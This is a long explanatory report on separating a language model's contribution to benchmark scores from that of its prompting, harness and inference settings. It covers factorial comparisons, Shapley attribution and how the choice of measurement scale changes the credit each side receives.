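# How much of an AI system's performance comes from the model, and how much from how it is used

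## The claim and what it would take to test it

A language model's test score depends on both the model and how people use it. The model is the trained network as its developer releases it, with its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) fixed. Use is everything people do to get results from that network, including how they word a question, what software they put around the network, and how many attempts they allow. A common claim is that the two multiply each other, and that the power of the model counts for more. Scores can rise because of a better model, better use of an old one, or both, and the claim is a rough guide to how much each contributed.

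### One model, run two ways

Suppose a programmer's online shop charges the wrong tax on some orders. She pastes the faulty function into a chat window and asks a model for a fix. The model writes new code in a single attempt, without being able to run it or open the other files that depend on the function. If the fix breaks something, she finds out later.

Now she puts the same model inside a program that gives it a terminal and a copy of the whole project. The model first outputs a command to list the files, and the program runs it and sends back the list. The model then reads two files, edits one and runs the tests. Two tests fail, and the program returns the failures as text, which the model uses to make a second edit. If the tests still fail after an hour, the program starts again from a clean copy. The model's weights are the same in both set-ups, but the second will fix some bugs that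 the first will not.

When she chooses her words in the chat window, she is prompting, which means writing the instructions, examples or requests to reason in steps that a model is given. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of such systems by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), describes prompting as a solution to the problem of how to express a request. Prompting can clarify a task or set the format of an answer, but it cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks or keep track of a situation that changes as the work goes on.

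The program with the terminal is a harness, which many people also call a scaffold. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. A model together with its harness makes an agent. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, give a formal definition of the harness as a loop:

1. Build the context. The harness starts from the current state (the history so far, the files, any plan, the remaining budget) and selects the text that the model will receive.
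2. Get the model's output. The model responds with some randomness, so the same context can produce a different response next time.
3. Execute the output. The harness carries out the requested action, say a command or a web search, and collects the result.
4. Update the state with that result.
5. Stop or repeat, according to a stopping rule that belongs to the harness.

Wang and colleagues define a harness as three procedures: C builds the context, U executes actions and updates the state, and T decides when to stop. The model is a probability distribution π over responses. On each turn, C computes a context c = C(s) from the state s, the model produces an action a drawn from π given c, and U executes a and returns an observation and the next state. The model only produces the action, and everything it receives and everything that happens to its output depends on the harness. Wang and colleagues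 therefore treat an agent's score as a property of the model and harness together.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Post-training follows the first large-scale training on text and teaches a model to follow instructions, reason or call tools. Its effects are in the weights, so this report counts them as part of the model. Inference compute is the computation used to run the model, and it counts as part of how the model is used. For years it was cheap. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, notes in lecture slides that a ChatGPT query without reasoning cost less than a penny while training costs grew rapidly. Brown (2026) writes in *RL for LLMs* that reasoning models scale inference as well as training, because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

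### The claim as a formula

Put as an equation, the claim says:

score = capability × quality of use

The formula has no known author, and people who talk this way rarely mean it exactly, but it has definite consequences. Suppose a strong model has a capability of 0.8 and a weak one 0.4, and careless use has a quality of 0.5 and careful use 0.75. The weak model then scores 20% with careless use and 30% with careful use, while the strong model scores 40% and 60%. Careful use adds 10 percentage points for the weak model and 20 for the strong one, so improving either ingredient is worth more when the other is good. Neither can replace the other, because a model with a capability near zero will score near zero with any harness.

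Testing this takes at least four measurements, with each of two models run under two kinds of use on the same tasks. In the example, the better model alone adds 20 points to the lowest score, and the better use alone adds 10. The strong model with careful use would score 50% if the two effects add and 60% if they multiply. An evaluator who never runs this fourth combination cannot tell whether the effects add or multiply, and many published comparisons include only two or three of the four. Nobody observes capability or quality of use directly, so evaluators also have to infer both by comparing scores.

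Those comparisons need care because a new harness often adds guidance, inference compute and chances to repair mistakes all at once, and any of these can raise the success rate. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) therefore says that an evaluation of any component should state what the added support changes, which outcome it affects and what resources it uses.

The second half of the claim, that the model counts for more, doesn't follow from the formula, because swapping the two factors gives the same score. It is a separate assertion, perhaps about how far each factor can vary in practice, and it needs its own evidence.

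### Who holds it, and who holds the opposite

Noam Brown comes closest to holding both halves of the claim. In the 2025 Latent Space interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he made the multiplicative argument that a model needs a certain level of capability before extra thinking helps. He thought that training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to reason at length would have gained almost nothing, much as a pigeon that thinks about chess for a thousand years will not get better at it. He also called harnesses a crutch and predicted that scale would eventually make them unnecessary. As an example, he pointed to the elaborate systems engineers had built to get something like reasoning out of non-reasoning models by calling them many times per question. Reasoning models then did this when simply given the question.

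Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has a similar view. In The Light Cone's *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, a podcast interview, he estimated that scaffolding improves performance by perhaps 10–20%, depending on the domain, until the next model wipes out the gain. In Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, Kilpatrick, who leads Google AI Studio, predicts that the rush to build harnesses will last roughly 12 months, because he expects models to absorb the scaffolding and run it natively.

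These predictions are hard to reconcile with the formula. If capability and use multiply, a good harness should improve performance more with next year's model, but Cherny expects it to add nothing. The formula could still hold if a newer model gets close to full quality of use without help, leaving the harness less to improve. That may well be right, but quality of use would then depend on the model, and the two factors would no longer be separate. *Beyond the Model* (2026) provides some evidence that the gain shrinks, finding that complex harnesses generally help less on software tasks as models improve.

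Others think the harness matters more than the model, or will. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a position paper, argues that on long tasks, the harness often affects performance more than the choice among models of comparable frontier capability. The abstract of a University of Washington talk, *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, argues the reverse of Brown's forecast, saying that as models reason better, the bottleneck moves to the software that turns their intentions into actions and reports the results back. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani offers a reason why harnesses might last, which is that each feature supplies a behaviour the model cannot deliver by itself. For example, a file system keeps work from one session to the next, and a sandbox makes it safe to run code. Better reasoning does not obviously remove the need for either, though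 it may remove the need for a planning prompt.

### Three meanings of "the model dominates"

Part of this disagreement is about what "the model dominates" means. It can mean that, among the options available today, the choice of model affects performance more than the choice of how to use it. It can mean that better models account for most of the progress over the years. Or it can mean that the model sets a limit on performance that better use cannot raise.

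Studies of today's options reach different conclusions. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) compared ninety agent runs that built the same application from one specification, with different models, two harnesses, two levels of reasoning effort, a testing tool and two design prompts. The model's capability tier had the largest effect. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models under five harnesses and found that the harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in outcomes. But Gundlach, Zachary Brown and colleagues, using results for 18 frontier models, found that scaffolds explained more of the variation than models did, after adjusting for price and benchmark. *How good is your harness?* reports that picking the best harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark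 for agents, improves performance about as much as picking the best model.

These results need not conflict, because each depends on which models and harnesses were compared. Mehta's runs spanned several generations of models but only two harnesses, so the choice of model could make a larger difference. If five nearly equal models were run under one excellent harness and one terrible one, the harness would seem to explain almost all of the difference in performance. A claim about dominance in this sense is incomplete until it names the models and the harnesses.

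Testing the claim in its historical sense requires other data, from old and new models each used with old and new methods. In his slides, Brown attributes AI's progress since 2019 primarily to scaling data and compute. He also presents reasoning as a new dimension for scaling, and the compute that reasoning uses at inference counts as part of how the model is used, so his attribution doesn't clearly favor the model. Cotra and Piper, in *Scale, schlep, and systems*, credit both the scaling of models and "schlep", the tedious work of making usable systems out of them.

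Brown's pigeon example is about the ceiling. This is the most intuitive of the three meanings and the hardest to establish, because even if ten methods fail to raise a weak model's performance, an eleventh might work. The ceiling may also apply to one kind of use and not another. Brown gives the example of a person's date of birth. A model without web access either knows the date or doesn't, and more thinking won't help. With a search tool, the same model can answer easily without any change to its weights, so the limit was on what it could do by thinking.

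Brown and the defenders of the harness could both be right, because the model can matter more in one sense and less in another. Suppose every model now on sale can fix the shop's tax bug if someone runs it well, but no model from 2020 could fix it under any harness. Then the model limits what any harness can achieve, and better models probably explain most of the historical progress, but a buyer today should focus on the harness.

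### Who needs the answer

The first meaning is the one that matters to a buyer. If the choice of model accounts for most of the difference in performance among current options, she can read a leaderboard, take the top model she can afford and put it in any reasonable harness. If not, she has to test combinations of model and harness on her own work. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes the purchase as two coupled choices, only one of which a leaderboard helps with, and reports that the same model can cost several times more under one harness than under another. The vendor's own harness is not a safe default for every workload. Changing the harness can even reverse the order of models within a benchmark, as *When Agents Fail* (2026) found, so the top model on a public leaderboard may not be the best one to buy.

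Developers who build products on models have to decide whether to improve the harness now or wait. Cherny's advice is to build for the model of six months from now, and Brown warned developers against spending six months on something they may throw out six months later. If the gains from a harness last, developers who follow that advice miss out on them. Developers also need to know where to look when quality drops. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) held the model constant across successive versions of coding agents' scaffolding and found significant swings in quality. A team that assumes the model is at fault would look for a new model and leave the bug in the scaffolding.

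Safety evaluators worry most that a poor harness will lead them to declare a model incapable of something dangerous that a better harness would bring out. The difference between the two results is called the elicitation gap. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, checked its own exposure to this problem in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). A researcher tried commercial harnesses and also made a run with four times the token budget, or 32 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). The larger budget barely changed the preliminary result, though he thought that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might make them moderately better. If the model sets a firm ceiling on performance, one competent harness and a generous budget may be enough for a safety test. Otherwise, evaluators have to try several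 harnesses and retest released models when better harnesses appear. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes that evaluators report a curve of performance against compute instead of a single number.

Forecasters need to know how much of AI progress comes from training and how much from use. If almost all of it comes from training, they can track chips, data and training budgets, and a model's abilities are largely fixed at release. If use contributes a good deal, abilities can rise after release without a new training run, and a forecast based on training compute will miss the gain. Who benefits also depends on whether the gains from training and use multiply. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that scaffolds complement investment in compute, but say they cannot show it with their data. If they are right, good scaffolds would help expensive models most and concentrate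 the industry in a few large firms. If scaffolds instead help cheap models most, small developers could catch up without training a frontier model.

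## Deciding what counts as the model and what counts as its use

Measuring how much performance comes from the model requires first deciding where the model ends and its use begins, and there are several reasonable places to draw that line. Suppose a developer trains its model to run the tests after every edit. A forecaster can reasonably credit the gain to training, while a buyer who used to put that instruction in her prompt can reasonably see it as an old trick that she no longer has to type.

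### The layers between training and the user

| Layer | Who can change it | What a change costs | Do the weights change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First training on text | The developer | A full training run | Yes |
| Post-training | The developer, or anyone who holds the weights | A further, usually smaller, training run | Yes |
| Reasoning effort | Whoever sends the request, within the settings on offer | More output tokens per answer | No |
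| Developer's system prompt | The company that runs the product | Very little | No |
| Tools | Whoever builds the harness | The work of building and running them | No |
| Harness | Whoever builds it | Engineering time, and often more tokens | No |
| Repeated attempts | Anyone willing to pay | Roughly in proportion to the number of attempts | No |
| User's prompt | The user | A few minutes | No |

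The earliest place to draw the boundary between the model and its use is right after the initial training. The argument for this is that only a few companies can afford that training, while far more people can afford what comes after it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* draws the boundary there and surveys tool use, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). Epoch AI found that each method's one-time cost was below 10% of the cost of the initial training, and often below 0.1%, though a few methods made the model up to 100 times more expensive to run. This boundary makes sense for someone asking what a thief could do with stolen weights, since the thief could train them further. It looks less natural now that developers use reinforcement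 learning, in which a model earns rewards for good answers, on a large scale.

Counting post-training as part of the model, and everything outside the weights as use, lets a tester hold the model fixed. The weights are a file, and two people who run the same file have the same model. Most buyers can't change that file, so this division also matches the choices they have. It follows from defining the model as the network its developer releases. An awkward consequence is that a hobbyist who fine-tunes an open model for an afternoon has made a new model by this definition.

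Reasoning effort is harder to place. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models accept an effort setting from none to max and that OpenAI bills the reasoning as output. The ability to reason at length came from training, but the setting changes only the inference compute, so the setting belongs with use. Many open models default to the top setting, so a comparison "at default settings" may test one model at full effort and another at moderate effort. GPT-5 routes each request to either a fast model or a deeper reasoning model, so a score for "GPT-5" may come from two networks in a proportion that the tester does not know.

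The system prompt is text that a company puts ahead of every conversation. It counts as use because it doesn't change the model's weights and the company can rewrite it in an afternoon, but the customer often can't see or edit it. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) could not test how custom system prompts affected OpenAI's o1-preview because OpenAI's interface did not offer them. For someone who pays for a chat subscription, it may be more practical to treat everything the vendor ships as the model. But then an improved system prompt would count as a better model.

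Tools and the harness both count as use, although training teaches a model to call the search engine that the harness supplies. A tester who switches the search engine off loses the benefit of both the training and the harness, and cannot tell from that test alone how much each contributed. Repeated attempts and the user's prompt are the clearest cases of use, since anyone can change them without training the model.

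### METR's 2024 study, counted two ways

In March 2024 METR tried to estimate how much more capable a model becomes after modest extra work on it. The study is still useful, though its models are old, because it measured the effects of post-training and use on the same tasks. METR built agents on GPT-3.5 Turbo and on three versions of GPT-4: the base model before OpenAI's post-training, the first public release, and the June 2023 update. It ran them on 195 tasks from 12 families, including repairing servers, building a small web service, estimating unknown quantities and answering difficult science questions. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task, by which point its success rate had levelled off.

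METR first compared versions of GPT-4 in the same simple harness, which had a short prompt and could run commands and Python code. The base model succeeded on about 5% of the tasks and the June version on about 30%. METR put the gain from post-training at 26 percentage points, which was comparable to the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its most elaborate harness.

Then METR kept the June version and improved the harness. It switched to OpenAI's chat format and added tools for editing files, browsing and looking at images. In the last version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a separate reward model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one. These changes raised the success rate from about 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

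The total gain is 34 points, and how it splits between model and use depends on what counts as the model, even though the task results are the same. If post-training counts as part of the model, the model accounts for 26 points and use for 8, or less than a quarter. If the model is the network as it stood after its first training, use accounts for all 34. The choice of definition also reverses the comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Under the first definition, replacing the model added about three times as much as METR's work on the harness. Under the second, the work done on a fixed GPT-4 added more than the step up from GPT-3.5 Turbo did, although that step is not a clean measure of the first training because OpenAI had post-trained GPT-3.5 Turbo too.

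The 26-point gap is uncertain. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and better prompts would probably have raised its score and shrunk the gap. METR also included some groups of tasks only after seeing an agent succeed on a few of them, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. But the gap could also be too small, because METR tried a limited set of techniques and expected others to find substantial room for improvement.

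The 8-point gain also depends on which harness METR started with. Two open-source harnesses, AutoGPT and one based on LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model. A team that began with AutoGPT and ended with METR's best harness would have reported a larger gain from use.

METR's final harness is hard to classify as either model or use. The weights that produced the actions stayed fixed, but the reward model was a fine-tuned copy of the same model. Counting the harness as use seems fairer, since the model OpenAI released did not change, but someone whose test is whether anything had to be trained would group it with post-training.

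### How step-by-step prompting moved into the weights

In 2022, whether a model reasoned in steps depended mostly on how it was used. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight solved examples before each question. On GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems, Google's PaLM 540B scored 17.9% when the examples gave only the answers and 56.9% when they also gave the steps. The previous record was 55%, set by a GPT-3 model fine-tuned for the task and paired with a second model trained to check its answers.

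Wei and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning steps mattered or only the extra computation they involved. When the examples led the model to write a row of dots before its answer, the model scored about the same as with no steps at all. It did no better when the reasoning came after the answer. Small models gained nothing from the method. PaLM 8B fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, and small models generally wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

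Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then removed the examples and added the sentence "Let's think step by step." This raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on the arithmetic problems in MultiArith, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the sentence seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when Kojima and colleagues worded the request for the final answer differently, the model scored 54.3% without the sentence and 52.3% with it. Most of the apparent gain on StrategyQA arose because the baseline prompt had produced answers in the wrong form.

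The model's weights did not change in these experiments, so all of the improvement was attributed to use. But the idea of having a model write out its steps began with training. Wei and colleagues cite work from 2017 and 2021 that trained models to do this, and they turned to prompting partly because large collections of written-out reasoning are expensive to make.

Models soon made those collections themselves. In a method called the Self-Taught Reasoner, a model writes several lines of reasoning for each question, and researchers keep the ones that reach the right answer, train the model on them, and repeat the process. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) traces another line of development through Galactica, a 2022 science model that worked problems out in a marked section of its output, to o1-preview. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 after using reinforcement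 learning to train it to reason before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an open model trained in a similar way. Developers can also train a much smaller model on a large one's reasoning, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so the method is no longer limited to models as large as those Wei and colleagues needed.

Medical exam questions offer a before-and-after comparison. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, developed a method of prompting GPT-4 that they called Medprompt. It works as follows:

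1. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning for each question in a training set, and the program throws away every case where the answer is wrong.
2. For each new question, the program finds the five most similar questions it has kept and puts them in the prompt along with their reasoning.
3. GPT-4 answers five times, with the multiple-choice options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

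On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, this method scored 90.2%. GPT-4 with five fixed examples had scored 81.4%. In the researchers' breakdown, the reasoning steps added 3.4 points, and the examples and the voting added 2.2 each. They warn that these shares would have been different if the parts had been added in another order.

Medprompt and the Self-Taught Reasoner begin in nearly the same way. In both, a model writes reasoning and a filter removes any that leads to a wrong answer. Medprompt then puts the remaining reasoning in the prompt, while the Self-Taught Reasoner trains it into the weights. If the model is defined by its weights, almost the same text counts as use in Medprompt and as part of the model in the Self-Taught Reasoner.

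A year later o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain prompt and no examples. Nori and colleagues also tested it on Japan's medical licensing exam of February 2024, which was held too late to be in its training data. It scored 98.2%, against 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. Medprompt was still ahead on a set of clinical knowledge questions, by 95.8% to 93.6%. Voting over several runs raised o1-preview's score on every benchmark, and telling it to take its time generally did too, but putting five examples in the prompt lowered its MedQA score. Step-by-step reasoning, which Medprompt had relied on the prompt to produce, was now trained into the model, but the user still had to add the voting.

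With plain prompts, the original GPT-4 scored 78.9% on MedQA, about 17 points below o1-preview, and an evaluator would credit the whole gain to the model. Some of it must come from the step-by-step reasoning that counted as use in 2023. These scores can't show how much, because o1-preview differs from GPT-4 in other ways too. GPT-4o, which is newer than GPT-4 but was not trained to reason this way, scored 84.4% with a plain prompt.

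The 2023 comparison may also have mixed a change of model with a change in prompting. According to the 2024 paper, the original Medprompt ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a version from November 2023, but a footnote indicates that the 81.4% baseline came from the first release of GPT-4. The paper's labels are inconsistent, so this is uncertain. If the footnote is right, some of the 8.8 points credited to prompting came from the newer model.

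Credit for an idea therefore tends to move from use to the model over time. In a yearly record, prompting's share would shrink even if writing out the steps helped as much as ever, because the steps would already be part of the baseline. Some credit can also move back. Raising the reasoning effort on a current model from none to max will probably improve its performance, and that gain counts as use because the setting is part of use. Claims that the model matters more now than in 2022 may reflect that developers have trained models to do what users used to ask for.

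### What a step-by-step prompt still adds

The usual advice for reasoning models is to leave out prompting techniques used with earlier models. *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) recommends straightforward prompts and cites OpenAI's guidance that reasoning models usually do well without examples or instructions to reason in steps. DeepSeek's researchers were concerned that examples might hurt these models, but *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) argues that examples still help and can reduce needless reasoning.

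Most of the recent tests used models that don't reason by default, and even there the results are mixed. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, had pairs of older and newer models write Python functions for 195 tasks. GPT-4o averaged about 83 successes with a plain prompt, 81 with an instruction to think step by step, and about 90 with examples of both correct and incorrect reasoning. Perhaps the examples helped because they gave the model information about the task, which an instruction to think carefully does not. The step-by-step instruction helped Mistral-7B and hurt the newer Mistral-Large, but the difference may be due to size as well as age, since Mistral-Large has 123 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and Mistral-7B has 7 billion.

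Rudyk and colleagues partly repeated an earlier experiment. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o solved 42.3% of the tasks, compared with 47.7% of the same tasks in the earlier experiment. That difference is larger than the effect of most of the prompts Rudyk's team was studying.

*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, reports larger effects. At one level of the test, a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points. At another level, most of the open models lost between 14 and 27 points. Much of that loss occurred because the models had to answer in a strict data format within a token limit, and the reasoning used up tokens they needed for the answer. Mistral-7B's share of answers in a valid format fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. The token limit is part of how the tester ran the model, so the prompt alone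 doesn't explain the loss.

On tasks that mostly involve reading and sorting text, asking a model to reason in steps can lower its performance. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) links longer reasoning to larger performance losses in four models, including GPT-4o. In one classification task in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), adding "Let's think step by step" to the default prompt lowered the score from 0.710 to 0.593, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

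The exact wording of a prompt also seems to matter less for larger models. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), larger models within a series were less sensitive to the prompt than smaller ones. But models that use only part of their weights for each token were more sensitive than models that use all of them.

On this evidence, telling a model to think step by step no longer reliably improves its performance, and is probably redundant for a reasoning model. Information about the task can still help, since training cannot supply facts that appear only in a shop's own files.

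### Writing the boundary down

It is best to settle the boundary before running anything, since it's tempting to move it once the scores are in. A short record is enough:

1. Name the exact release of each model, with its date. Note any product that switches between models on its own.
2. Go through the eight layers and write down the setting of each, including defaults that nobody touched. Mark which layers will vary and which will stay fixed.
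3. Assign each layer that varies to the model or to use, and give the reason: who can change it, what it costs, or whether the weights change.
4. List any other trained network in the system, such as a reward model, and assign that too.
5. Where a vendor hides a layer, write "unknown" and credit any gain to the product as a whole.
6. Plan to work out the split twice, with post-training on each side. If the verdict flips, report both versions.

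For the programmer with the tax bug, the record might list one model release, medium effort, a system prompt she can't see, a terminal and a test runner as tools, at most two attempts, and one fixed prompt. If she then switches to a newer model with a higher default effort, she can see from the record that both the model and the effort setting changed.

Even with a record, a tester can lose track of the boundary between the model and its use during the work. One sign is a model name that covers more than one release, as "GPT-4" may have done in the Medprompt comparison. Another is a sudden jump in the number of tokens per answer, which suggests that the effort setting or the number of attempts has changed along with whatever the tester meant to change. A third is unequal help, such as weeks spent on prompts for the new model and an afternoon on prompts for the old one. If a well-known prompt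 stops helping, the tester should check whether the new model already does what the prompt asks before concluding that the idea behind it no longer matters.

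## Swapping one thing at a time, and whether the two multiply

Once an evaluator has drawn the boundary between model and use, she can change what lies on one side and leave the other side alone. Dividing a gain between the two takes the same four runs as testing the formula, all on the same tasks and with the same scoring. The scores from the earlier example will do again, with the weak model and careless use now called old:

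| | Old use | New use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 20% | 30% |
| New model | 40% | 60% |

Statisticians call this a two-by-two factorial design. Medical researchers use it to test two treatments in one trial, in which some patients get one treatment, some the other, some both and some neither. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) explains that every patient provides information about both treatments, so the trial needs fewer people than two separate ones would.

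If a vendor releases a new model together with a new scaffold and the score rises from 20% last year to 60% this year, those two scores alone can't show how much of the gain came from each. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) notes that researchers rarely answer this question directly for agents. Its framework, Corral, varies the model and the scaffold independently on a fixed set of tasks.

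People have settled similar questions in older areas of computing by swapping one part at a time. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) cites a study of mathematical optimization software in which researchers ran new solvers on old computers and old solvers on new ones. They found that hardware had become about 20 times faster, while the algorithms had improved by a factor of about nine on one class of problems and about 50 on another.

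The run most often missing is the old model with the new use. The vendor may have withdrawn the old model, or the model may never have learned to call the new harness's tools. If an evaluator estimates the missing score instead of measuring it, her result depends on how she assumes the two effects combine. Given the other three scores, she would estimate 40% if she assumed that the effects add, and 30% if she assumed that they multiply.

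### The order of the swaps changes the credit

The old model with the old use scores 20%. If the evaluator swaps the model first, the score rises to 40%, and swapping the use then raises it to 60%, so the model and the use each get 20 points of credit. If she swaps the use first, the score rises to 30%, and swapping the model then raises it to 60%, so the use gets 10 points and the model gets 30. Both calculations are correct, but the model's share of the gain is half in the first and three quarters in the second.

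The disagreement comes from the interaction, which in points is

60 − 40 − 30 + 20 = 10

These 10 points appear only when both changes are in place, so whichever change is made last is credited with them. Wang and colleagues apply the same kind of subtraction to their grid of models and harnesses to break down the variation across many scores instead of a single gain.

Papers on agents sometimes add parts in a single order without discussing the choice. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) defines the gain from each of five parts of a harness as the difference between one version of the agent and the next, with planning added first and replanning last. It proposes to use these differences to judge whether the benefit comes mainly from planning or from how the agent schedules its steps. If the parts interact, adding them in another order could reverse that judgment.

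Ablation, another common method, removes one part from the finished system and measures the loss. In the example, taking the new use away from the best system loses 20 points, but adding it to the old system gains only 10. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) measures four parts of an agent's prompt both ways, adding each one alone and removing each one from the full set. One part provided nearly all the value. The full set gained far less than the sum of the parts' separate gains. This interaction is the opposite of the one in the example, where the model and use together gain 40 points, more than the sum of their separate gains of 20 and 10.

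Which order is right depends on what someone has already decided. A company whose vendor is about to retire the old model will move to the new one anyway, and wants to know whether to rebuild its harness afterward. It needs the model-first order, in which the rebuild adds 20 points. A team that has already rebuilt its harness and is wondering whether a more expensive model is worth the money needs the use-first order, in which the model adds 30. The programmer with the tax bug may be able to make only one change this year. She should compare the two first steps, 20 points for the model and 10 for the use, and ignore the extra 10 unless she expects to make both changes.

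### Averaging the two orders

Someone who is writing a history, or splitting a bonus between a model team and a harness team, has no decision that would fix the order. The usual solution is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. It works as follows:

1. List every order in which the changes could happen.
2. For each order, note how much each change adds when its turn comes.
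3. Average those amounts for each change.

In the example, the model adds 20 points in one order and 30 in the other, so its Shapley value is the average, 25. The change in how the model is used adds 20 and 10 points in those same orders, so its value is 15. The two values add up to the full gain of 40. With only two changes, the method gives each one the effect it has on its own plus half of the interaction.

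Erdil and Besiroglu divided progress in image recognition among algorithms, compute and data using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over the six orders in which the three can change. They note that only this method has a certain set of desirable properties, including that the shares add up to the total. For the step from AlexNet, a network from 2012, to the later ResNet-50, they attributed about 65% of the improvement to algorithms and 35% to compute. Nobody had trained a network for every combination, so they estimated the missing scores with a formula fitted to published results. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports a similar analysis for text, which attributes between 60% and 95% of the improvement to compute.

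Averaging removes the effect of order, but the answer still depends on where the comparison starts and ends. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that estimates of algorithmic progress vary strongly with compute scale and the reference point.

The method also works for the parts of a harness, though the number of runs doubles with each part. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) covers all 32 combinations of five components with an 8-billion-parameter model. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from several documents, tool use had a Shapley value of 17.7 points and planning had −2.9, so planning made the agent worse on average. On GSM8K, the agent scored 43% with three of the components and 24% with all five, although these scores came from only 100 questions. The five Shapley values on GSM8K add up to exactly 24 points, so the calculation must have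 counted the score with no components as zero.

Splitting the interaction evenly is only a convention. No swap in the two-by-two table raises the score by 25 points, so a buyer who expects the new model to add 25 will be wrong with either harness. Reporting that the model alone adds 20 points, the use alone adds 10, and combining them adds another 10 is more informative.

### The same four scores on three scales

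The arithmetic so far has been in percentage points. Measured as ratios, the two changes don't interact. The new model alone doubles the old score, the new use alone multiplies it by 1.5, and the two together triple it, from 20% to 60%, which matches 2 × 1.5 = 3. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the gain can be divided the same way whichever change comes first. The model gets log 2 / log 3, or 63%, and use gets the other 37%.

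A little algebra explains how the same scores can interact in points but not in ratios. If the starting score is s, and the two changes multiply it by a and b, the interaction in points is

sab − sa − sb + s = s(a − 1)(b − 1)

This is positive whenever both changes help. In the example it is 20 × 1 × 0.5 = 10 points. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) proves the general result for causes of disease. It also proves that when effects only add in points, their combined effect is smaller than if they multiplied.

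Suppose the fourth score had been 55% instead of 60%. The two changes would seem to reinforce each other in points, because adding their effects predicts 50%, but to interfere with each other in ratios, because multiplying predicts 60%. According to *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, even the direction of an interaction can change with the scale. An evaluator can't avoid the problem by finding a case with no interaction. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that if both factors affect the outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one of these two scales.

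A simulation in the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows the same thing with 1,000 artificial observations, constructed so that two causes multiply each other. Their interaction is significant in a regression on the raw outcome but not in a regression on its logarithm.

Log-odds are a third scale. The odds are successes divided by failures, so a score of 20% has odds of 0.25. The new model raises them to 0.67, a factor of 2.67, and the new use raises them to 0.43, a factor of 1.71. If the two effects were separate on this scale, the odds with both changes would be 0.25 × 2.67 × 1.71 = 1.14, or a score of 53%. The actual score is 60%, so the two changes still interact, though less than they do in points.

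| Scale | Fourth score with no interaction | Model's share, model first | Model's share, use first | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points | 50% | 50% | 75% | 62.5% |
| Ratios | 60% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Log-odds | 53% | 55% | 70% | 62% |

The averages nearly agree here, but with other numbers they might not. Suppose a new model raises a score from 1% to 30%, and a new harness then raises it to 90%. The harness added 60 points and the model added 29, so the harness contributed about twice as much in points. But the model contributed far more in ratios, because it multiplied the score by 30 while the harness multiplied it by 3. Someone who wants to favor either the model or the harness can do so by choosing the scale.

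### Multiplication fails near the ceiling

Take an easier benchmark, on which the old model scores 60% with the old use. The new model alone scores 80%, and the new use alone takes the old model to 90%. If the effects multiply, the two together should score

60% × (80/60) × (90/60) = 120%

which is impossible. Adding the effects in points does no better, since it predicts 110%. Log-odds have no ceiling at 100%, and they predict 96%.

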